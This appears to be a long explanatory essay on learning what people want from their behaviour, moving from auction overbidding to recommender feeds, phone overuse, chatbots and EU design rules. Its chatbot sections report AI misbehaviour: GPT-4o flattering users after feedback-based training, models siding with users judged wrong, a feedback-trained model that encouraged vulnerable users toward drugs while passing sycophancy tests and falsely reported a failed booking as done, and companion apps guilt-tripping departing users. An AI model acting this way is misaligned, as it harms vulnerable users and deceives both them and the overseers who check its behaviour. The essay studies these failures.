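The fever term may really be enjoyment, making the card plus the thrill worth $41.20, but the recommendation would still be poor for buyers. Suppose that in a second-price auction the winner values the card at $50 and the runner-up values it at $40. In a slow sale, the winner pays $40 and gains $10. In a fast sale, the thrill raises the value of winning to $51.20 for the winner and $41.20 for the runner-up, so the winner pays $41.20 and still gains $10, while the seller receives the extra $1.20.

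*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travelers want from the routes they take, explains that if a model leaves out something that affects choices, the estimated preferences can wrongly include its effect. For example, if a driver avoids a bridge because they wrongly believe it is closed, a model that leaves out beliefs can mistake this for a dislike of bridges.

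A good fit does not rule this out. Xing shows that if people have a consistent pull toward certain options, such as answers in a familiar format, the standard formula can still fit their choices perfectly, because it adds the pull to the estimated quality of those options.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Adding a fever term would fix the example above, but only because that example defines fever as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot establish that something is an error.

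A person can be modelled as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Dana paid $140 for a board game that a shop was selling for $129.95. Here are three accounts of her:

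- She is perfectly rational, and wanted to do exactly what she did.
- She is perfectly irrational, wanted the opposite, and always picks the worst option available.
- She wants nothing in particular, and this is just how she behaves.

Both accounts fit everything Dana has done and predict the same future behaviour. The second is absurd, but no further purchase would be evidence against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Given a description of Dana's behaviour, a programmer could produce any of the three accounts with a line or two of extra code. A sensible account would be longer because it would also have to specify when Dana gets carried away, by how much, and which of her other choices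 to trust. Reversing both the wants and the planner of a sensible account adds almost nothing to its length, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether Dana likes board games or hates them.

The last step, that sensible accounts are longer, is a conjecture supported by examples. The measure also depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. But the basic point doesn't depend on simplicity. To learn what people want from what they do, a system needs some assumption about how they make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, and often agree. Someone who watched Dana bid would probably guess that she likes the game and got carried away.

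The usual assumption that errors are random is one of these, and so is treating the calm Dana's judgment as the one that counts. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) makes this explicit by separating the utility that people act on from the standard an outside evaluator uses to judge the outcome. The evaluator has to choose that standard, including how far into the future to look.

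A related problem in economics is that a person's choices over time don't reveal their preferences, patience and beliefs all at once without further restrictions, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It helps to know one of them already. For example, a tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can infer the player's beliefs from their choice of serve.

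In a laboratory auction, the experimenter decides what the item is worth to each bidder, so any bid above that amount in a second-price auction is a mistake, at least if only money matters. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning how people err in tasks with known rewards, which could help to interpret their behaviour in other settings. This works only if people make similar mistakes in both settings. A correction based on fast laboratory auctions could do harm in slow eBay auctions, where bidders showed little sign of auction fever.

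Beginners are even harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well and whose average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero. An observer can generally work out only which option this person likes best in each situation. That isn't enough to tell whether a slightly better card is worth a much more stressful auction.

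### Separating value from temptation

One response is to choose a normative assumption openly and build a system on it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives every item two scores for each user: enrichment, what the user gets from it, and temptation, how strongly it attracts them regardless of that benefit. In its model, people choose whatever has the highest combined score, and they can always choose something outside the platform.

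Suppose that enrichment counts for a quarter of a user's choice and temptation for three quarters:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Scrolling on another site | 1 | 5 | 4 |

A system that learns from clicks would recommend the cat video, which would give the user a value of 2. Recommending the documentary, the most enriching item, does even worse, because the user ignores it, goes to the other site and gets 1. The best choice is the popular science video, which is just tempting enough to keep the user from leaving and gives them 5.

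Adding the cat video to the page as a second option would reduce that 5 to 2. In the standard theory, an extra option can't hurt anyone, since people can ignore it.

The right recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Suppose the alternative is studying for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, and therefore a choice score of 3. Any of the three videos would then draw the user away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing.

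Anwar and colleagues estimate the two scores by combining clicks with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when rating items than when choosing them, because rating takes more thought. In simulations with 1,000 users, their recommender gave people more enrichment than the alternatives they tested. When the platform's items were generally better than what people would find elsewhere, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it kept people away from something worse.

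A further test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data doesn't show which films people chose from, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The test shows that the method works with realistic tastes if people behave as the model assumes, but it is weaker evidence that people do behave that way. For example, someone may give a serious documentary five stars because they think they ought to like it.

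Users can also try to correct a system themselves. In the model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), they do this by deliberately engaging less with whatever tempts them.

### What other data can add

Some data are still more informative than others under Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Given a reasonable assumption about what counts as a mistake, better data can show how large the mistakes are.

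In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a simple count of visitors helps distinguish better content from more moreish content. A second user whose time is worth twice as much as the first user's (*W* = 2) would gain 2 per visit at the starting point in the first table. Better content would raise that to 5. The first version of the more moreish content would lower it to −2, so this user would stop visiting, while the first user would stay twice as long as before. If visits get longer and fewer people come, the platform should suspect moreishness.

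The time people take to decide can also be informative. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices indicated which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer. Their response times contained some of that information, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help distinguish people who see little difference between two answers from people who haven't looked properly, though judging angles is very different from judging advice.

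Developers can also give less weight to choices that people probably made badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting *β* instead of keeping it fixed, so that less reliable comparisons affect the reward model less. Developers still need to know which comparisons are less reliable.

Sometimes a system has to change what happens to people to learn how they err. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who tries different options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of those results. Suppose 40 percent of a user's sessions on a site go well, and the user remembers half of the bad ones as good. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user for whom 70 percent of sessions go well, if both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. An observer who sees only the two users' actions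 could do no better than guess which is which, however long the observer watched.

The researchers then let the system make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with strong confirmation bias, who dismisses bad results more readily the surer they are, keeps choosing it. The system can therefore tell the two apart if the user was confident enough to begin with. But the test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on what the user believes. For example, a person who overlooks some good results but notices every bad one will react to a run of failures as an unbiased person would. A site using this test would also have to give its users bad results on purpose, which would be hard to justify to them.

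Varying the countdown on an auction site is much less intrusive. The site could assign 10-second and 60-second countdowns at random. If bids for the same card then average $40 with the 60-second countdown and $41.20 with the 10-second one, the shorter countdown caused the extra $1.20. Someone at the site would still have to decide which of the two numbers to train the software on.

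## What has been observed in recommenders and chatbots

The trading card that seemed to gain $1.20 in value under a short countdown was an invented example. To show that something similar happens in a real recommender or chatbot, researchers would have to establish three things: that its developers trained it on users' behaviour or chose it for its effect on that behaviour, that what users did differed from their considered preferences, and that this left them worse off. Most studies so far have established only one or two of these.

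### Feeds ranked by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed, which showed the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

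To find out whether people also preferred what it showed them, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users that February. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers compared them with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

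| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

For tweets in general, the time users spent and what they said they wanted agreed, but only narrowly. They diverged slightly for political tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, a reader comparing a random political tweet from each feed would prefer the one from the chronological feed about 55% of the time.

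The study measured how people felt right after reading each tweet. The ranked feed made them angrier, but also slightly happier, and it isn't clear that either feeling lasts. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. Those experiments couldn't detect whether ranking changes what people post.

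The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side than Twitter's feed, and about as much toward the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and people were not shown more from their own side.

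A quick yes or no to a tweet is less impulsive than a click, but it is still not quite a considered preference. People can say yes to an insult because they dislike its target.

The way researchers ask people about their preferences may also matter. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with the reliable sources any more in the mock feed. In interviews, they arranged feeds for a fictional user, which mixed political viewpoints about as much as a feed ranked by total engagement.

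That is more encouraging than the Twitter result, but people may be more open-minded on someone else's behalf, or when an interviewer is watching. The researchers had also chosen a politically mixed set of posts. The study can't show how common the gap between clicks and coins is, because the researchers wanted to know how people explain it and excluded four people whose clicks and coins didn't conflict in the way they were studying.

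### Time that people would rather not spend

Answering a survey question commits people to nothing, so what they say they want is more convincing when they act on it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which they together call social media.

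Some participants could use the app to set daily limits that took effect the next day. The limits were optional, and 89 percent of this group set them. Over 12 weeks, the group's average use was 22 minutes a day (16 percent) lower than the control group's. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. A limit that someone sets the day before is close to a considered preference, and people who wanted every minute they spent would have little reason to pay for one.

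Other participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Use seems to be partly a habit, so an extra hour today leads to more use later.

The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model, and it is more than double the reduction people achieved with limits. *Digital Addiction* (2022), their original paper, reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which may be one reason they didn't set stricter limits.

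The measured harm was modest. Being paid to cut back raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The model's estimate of the average loss from overuse is $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year.

This is the best evidence that people's behaviour differs from their considered preferences, but it is little help in judging the role of ranking. Nobody in the experiment varied what the apps showed, and a web browser has no feed. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in a US court case for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Allcott and colleagues can't tell how much of their 48 minutes comes from such design and how much from having friends online. Their data also predate much of the growth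 in short videos, which may be harder to stop watching. But they guided people through setting limits that matched their own goals, and an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect.

### An update that won its tests

Chatbot developers can ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

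OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it.

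Return visits also counted in its favour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going.

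User feedback therefore influenced the model twice, first in training and then when OpenAI chose which version to release. The mistake was to treat a trial showing that people liked this version and came back to it as enough evidence that the update was good for them. The optimizer's curse doesn't seem to be the cause, since the trial's findings were accurate as far as anyone knows.

The complaints suggest that many users didn't want flattery once they recognized it. But the people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the model in the trial, and nobody has published what the trial users thought a month later. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

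The evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Most of these cases can't be due to an update that lasted a few days, and a list of cases can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI's chief executive said the version the company restored was also too sycophantic.

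A month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people had already found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Either heavy use harmed them, or people who were already struggling talked to the chatbot more. The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks in long sessions, but OpenAI didn't add reminders until months later.

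In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came to do. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. In October, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, because someone who gets a quick answer may well come back. But return visits had also been higher with the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

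### Advice that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed what users had done or planned 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which are now old, so current rates may differ.

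They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the endorsing version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it for similar questions.

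A system trained on those ratings would learn to side with its users. This is still a prediction, because the researchers told these chatbots how to behave, but it fits OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

It is harder to say whether the flattered users were worse off. In the live conversations, nobody else had judged who was at fault, and some of these people may have had nothing to apologize for. Two related experiments avoid this problem by asking people to imagine themselves in disputes where the forum had judged them at fault. The effects were larger in these experiments, but the relationships were imaginary. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may be because disapproval made people more willing to apologize. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation. Asking them again a week later, once they had heard from the other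 person, would test whether they still thought the flattering advice was better.

### The users who can be swayed

Even if most users give a low rating to advice that encourages a bad habit, their ratings may not protect the users who like such advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show why in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up only if the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

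Suppose 98 of 100 users reward honest advice and the other two reward encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can get at most 98 thumbs-up, by being honest, but one that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100. In the simulations, even when only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before.

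This differs from an auction, where two overbidders are enough to change the sale price. If a chatbot exploits two users in 100, the other 98 conversations contain no evidence of it, and the average across all 100 barely changes.

In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Even users who were not especially vulnerable could be misled, because none of them could see what the tool had done.

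Here training on user feedback clearly caused the behaviour, which no study of a commercial system has shown so directly. But the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so they built in the gap between ratings and welfare. They never tested the trained models on real people. Their conclusion applies to a real chatbot if even a small minority of its users reward harmful answers, which seems likely but is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is much less than 2 percent, but it would be about 1.2 million people, and attachment isn't the same as rewarding bad advice.

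### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with guilt, pressure or a similar tactic in 37 percent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

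Users said goodbye in only 11.5 to 23 percent of conversations in the three sets of real chatbot conversations that the researchers checked, which came from other services or from Flourish. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, they would encounter these tactics in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and had to send it a goodbye. They could leave as soon as it replied. The table shows how long they stayed and how many more messages they sent, on average:

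| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence that the extra engagement was unwanted, although the researchers had prompted the first goodbye. People lost at most a minute and a half, and nobody has measured how such replies affect a lonely person who gets them every night.

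The audit also doesn't show why the apps reply as they do. A company may have trained its chatbot to lengthen sessions or instructed it to be clingy, or the chatbot may be playing a possessive character.

In a final experiment, these tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company has some reason to avoid them. But people objected most to coercive or needy replies, and the most effective reply was not coercive or needy. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations might therefore stop using the pleading replies but continue using the hint.

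### Where the comparison with auctions fails

An analyst could tell that Dana overpaid for her board game by comparing her price with the shop's, but a conversation with a chatbot has no posted price. The user might otherwise have called a friend, searched the web or gone to bed early, and an analyst can't tell which from the chatbot's records. Laboratory experiments can't fill this gap as they can for auctions, because nobody can assign a value to comfort or advice. The $4.62 loss from overusing social media is the closest thing to an overpayment in these studies, but it was estimated with a model, not by comparing two prices.

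Auctions are also easier to judge because bidders' excitement passes. Considered preference is a less useful standard when using a product changes what a person wants. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users were still using it every day, Fortune (2026) reported, and many objected, partly because they found its successor cold. They knew the alternative and had had plenty of time to think. Perhaps GPT-4o was better for them, or perhaps months of agreeable conversation had made them want agreement. Asking them to reflect more carefully wouldn't settle this, because they would still be judging by their current preferences. Researchers could ask people before they start using a chatbot and again a year later, but if the answers differed, the researchers would still have to decide which answer to believe.

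The benefits also differ in scale. An auction buyer who overpays could have had the same game for less, so they lose little by being sent to the shop. Social media users have no equally good substitute without the overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans $20.3 billion a year, but they also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that companion apps can relieve loneliness. Someone may gain a lot from the first half hour of use even if the third leaves them slightly worse off.

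Anyone redesigning such a system therefore has to work out which people would rather do without which minutes or answers. In the phone experiment, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A change that helped the second group could easily annoy the first.

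## Changing the sale: format, information, pace and limits

A platform that wants fewer people to overpay first has to find out why they do it. Showing the shop price next to the bid button helps a buyer who never saw that price, but not one who saw it and got carried away. For each cause of overpaying, the table lists a change that might help and a result that would suggest the platform had misjudged the cause.

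| Cause | Change to try | Result that points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the rules | A rising price, or a sealed bid presented as one | Bidders still go past limits they set beforehand |
| Missing a cheaper listing | Shop price and total cost beside the bid button | People who have seen the lower price still bid above it |
| Getting caught up in the contest | A slower ending and a reminder of the earlier maximum | People choose the same high bids when calm |
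| Spending too much over many sales | A limit that takes time to lift | People who stay within their limit still regret single purchases |
| Abandoning a plan made beforehand | Software that bids up to a fixed maximum | Users keep raising the maximum during the sale |

### A rising price or a sealed maximum

In a sealed second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, but many people bid more. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, assigned each student a value for the item, up to $28.30, and found that 67 percent of bids were above the bidder's assigned value with five bidders, and 58 percent with ten.

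The students got little warning that bidding above their value was a mistake, because winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. They paid the second-highest bid, which was usually below their value. Only 2 of 21 students ended up consistently bidding their exact value.

A rising price mostly prevents people from bidding above their value. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that ascending auctions ended close to the predicted price after a brief learning period, while sealed second-price auctions kept ending too high. In the ascending auctions, a clock raised the price in small steps, and anyone who dropped out could not return. According to EconPort's teaching guide, *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, bidders could see the price pass their value before they had lost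 anything.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains precisely why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if, at the first point where a bidder could depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Ben values the item at $80. If he leaves when the clock is at $50, he gains nothing. If he plans to stay until $80, he might gain something and can't lose money. Once the clock passes $80, he gains nothing by leaving but would lose money by winning. He can make both decisions without considering what the other bidders might do.

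In a sealed auction, Ben might compare a bid of $80 with a bid of $90. At best, the $90 bid wins the item for very little, and at worst, the $80 bid loses it, so $90 can look better. To see that it isn't, he has to consider each possible rival bid and notice that whenever $90 wins at a price below $80, a bid of $80 would have won at the same price.

Li tested the theory with 144 students in groups of four, who bid for prizes worth between $10 and $130. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which should be zero.

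| | Sealed bids | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| First five rounds | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Last five rounds | $4.99 | $1.77 |

The errors in the sealed auctions were large, given that a winner could expect to make only about $4 if everyone bid correctly. The clock auction also did better in an unfamiliar version of the game with a random extra charge, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from people having seen auctions before.

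Li's clock also displayed how many bidders remained, which may have helped bidders. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, reconstructed typical human errors from published experiments. They estimated the errors at 9.3 percent of the correct bid for sealed auctions, 5.8 percent for a clock that hides the number of remaining bidders, and 3.5 percent for one that shows it. The 5.8 percent figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 2.3 to 10.1 percent.

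However, a live clock also brings back the rivalry and time pressure behind bidding fever. A sealed maximum bid protects people from both, but they find it harder to understand.

A clock auction that raises the price slowly and doesn't name rival bidders would avoid much of the problem, but all the bidders have to be present at the same time. Li's clock auctions took nearly two minutes on average, so the format suits a live show but not a sale that lasts a week.

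The other possibility is to keep the sealed bid but present it as a clock auction. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which this made people considerably more likely to bid their value. A site could collect each bidder's maximum privately, then play back a rising price, with bidders dropping out at their maximums. They couldn't respond during the playback, so they couldn't get carried away. Practice with ascending auctions might also help. Harstad (2025), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that people who had taken part in one later bid closer to their value in sealed auctions.

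eBay's usual format has some of the drawbacks of both. It asks for a maximum, like a sealed auction, and then shows people the contest and invites them back in.

A fully sealed format prevents bidders from learning from one another's bids, which is a drawback when the item has a common value. The platform may also have little reason to correct misunderstandings. In the laboratory, sealed auctions ended at higher prices because people misunderstood them, and a site that takes a commission would earn more from those higher prices.

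### Putting the other price beside the button

Experience alone may not make buyers notice a cheaper listing. Lee and Malmendier found that experienced eBay users bid above the retailers' price for Cashflow 101 just as often as inexperienced ones. This strengthens the case for showing bidders that price as they bid.

The display has to include postage. Suppose Dana is about to bid $140 for the game in an auction with $12.51 postage, while a retailer charges $129.95 plus $9.95 postage. The button could show that she may pay $152.51 and that the same game is available now for $139.90. It could also show that the auction stops being cheaper at a bid of $127.39, which is $2.56 below the retailer's price before postage.

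Displaying a comparison price puts almost no burden on buyers, but the platform has to match the listings correctly. Comparing an electric shaver with a spare part would be worse than showing no comparison. It is also unclear how widely to search for lower prices. Lee and Malmendier cite Ariely and Simonson's finding that 98.8 percent of eBay prices for CDs, books and films were above the lowest price found in a ten-minute online search. Some of the cheaper shops would have been unfamiliar or slow to deliver, so a price on the same site, for the same item in the same condition, is a fairer comparison.

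Sellers could also misuse the display. Some researchers suggest that sellers already set high fixed prices to change what bidders think an item normally costs. If a seller can choose the price beside the button, a bid of $140 might look like a bargain next to an offer of $180 that nobody has accepted. The site should instead show the lowest matching offer from any seller.

Some people will overbid even with a good display, since some students in Freeman and colleagues' experiment bid above a fixed price they had just looked up.

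### Slowing the last few bids

If people overbid because a rival has just replied, they may need more time before they answer. Laboratory experiments show that speed can matter, but they compared intervals of seconds, so they offer little guidance on whether a website should give bidders, say, one minute or ten.

Lee and Malmendier tested whether time spent in an auction, including time in the lead, made Cashflow bidders more attached to an item and so more likely to overbid. They found no link between that time and overbidding, so slowing the sale seems unlikely to cause much extra overbidding. It could still disappoint more people, since first-time eBay bidders who lost suddenly after a long lead were less likely to come back.

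The message that tells people they have been outbid is easier to change than the auction's timing. A better message would remind Dana that on Monday she gave $125 as the most she would pay, and that the retailer still has the game. It would also put the option to stop next to the option to raise her bid.

This reminder won't mean much to incremental bidders, who enter a low first figure on purpose. The site could identify them by separately asking for a true maximum and promising not to bid with it. If people ignore the reminder but stay below their true maximum, the extra bids probably aren't a problem.

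### Limits that can wait until tomorrow

None of these changes would stop someone from making fifty reasonable purchases in a month and regretting the total. That person needs a spending limit that stays in place even when they want to lift it. Whatnot's limit might not, because users can raise it during a show.

The best evidence that people want such limits is the phone experiment in *Digital addiction*, where the limits people set took effect the next day. An auction site could copy the delay by letting people lower a limit at once but raise it only after 24 hours. Bidders close to their limit could still decide to spend more, but not during the same show.

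A delay before users can lift a spending limit will sometimes block a good purchase, such as a rare card that won't be for sale tomorrow. It may also discourage people from setting a limit at all. Suppose all users overspend by the same amount. If 60 percent of them set a limit they could lift at once, and it cut their overspending by 10 percent, total overspending would fall by 6 percent. If only 20 percent accepted a limit with a delay, but it cut their overspending by 40 percent, the total would fall by 8 percent, though the other 80 percent of users would be unprotected. A site could offer both kinds of limit.

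Another option is to let buyers change their minds afterwards. In the EU, people who buy online from a business can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The Consumer Rights Directive makes an exception for public auctions, but it defines these as auctions that consumers can attend in person. Buyers on a site like eBay can therefore normally withdraw if the seller is a business, but not if the seller is a private individual.

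Withdrawal helps more with large mistakes than with small ones. If Dana returned her game and bought from the retailer, her total would fall from $152.51 to $139.90, but buyers usually pay for return postage, which could cancel out the $12.61 saving. Withdrawal also leaves the seller with a returned item after the other bidders have gone elsewhere. If returns are easy, some people may bid more carelessly.

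### What EU law may require

The European Commission has proposed stricter rules on online design. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The ban would apply to any business with an online interface, whereas the existing ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover.

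The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and companies that break them could be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

The Commission had already proposed the KIDS Act on children's online safety in September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would also ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

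A real auction countdown isn't a false claim, so that last ban wouldn't affect it. Whether a ten-second extension counts as manipulative or addictive would depend on the final text and how authorities apply it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A livestream design that manipulates people into watching for another hour could therefore break the rules even if they buy nothing.

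In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. That is a fair criticism of an off switch, because the people who most need it have to find it and then keep the feature off. Most people in the phone experiment did set limits, but with the researchers' guidance.

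### Letting software do the bidding

Software can apply a maximum bid that the user chose calmly before the bidding started. eBay's proxy bidding already does this for a single auction. Agents based on large language models (LLMs) could do more, such as searching for listings and comparing postage costs. Several recent experiments have tested whether these agents also avoid human bidding mistakes.

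Language models avoid some of people's bidding mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested five models, and in second-price auctions with private values, GPT-5-mini's bids were off by only 0.2 percent on average. Most of the others made larger errors, usually in the opposite direction from people. About 92 percent of people's wrong bids in one such experiment were too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's were too low. An agent that bids too low won't overpay, but it will lose some auctions that its user would have been glad to win.

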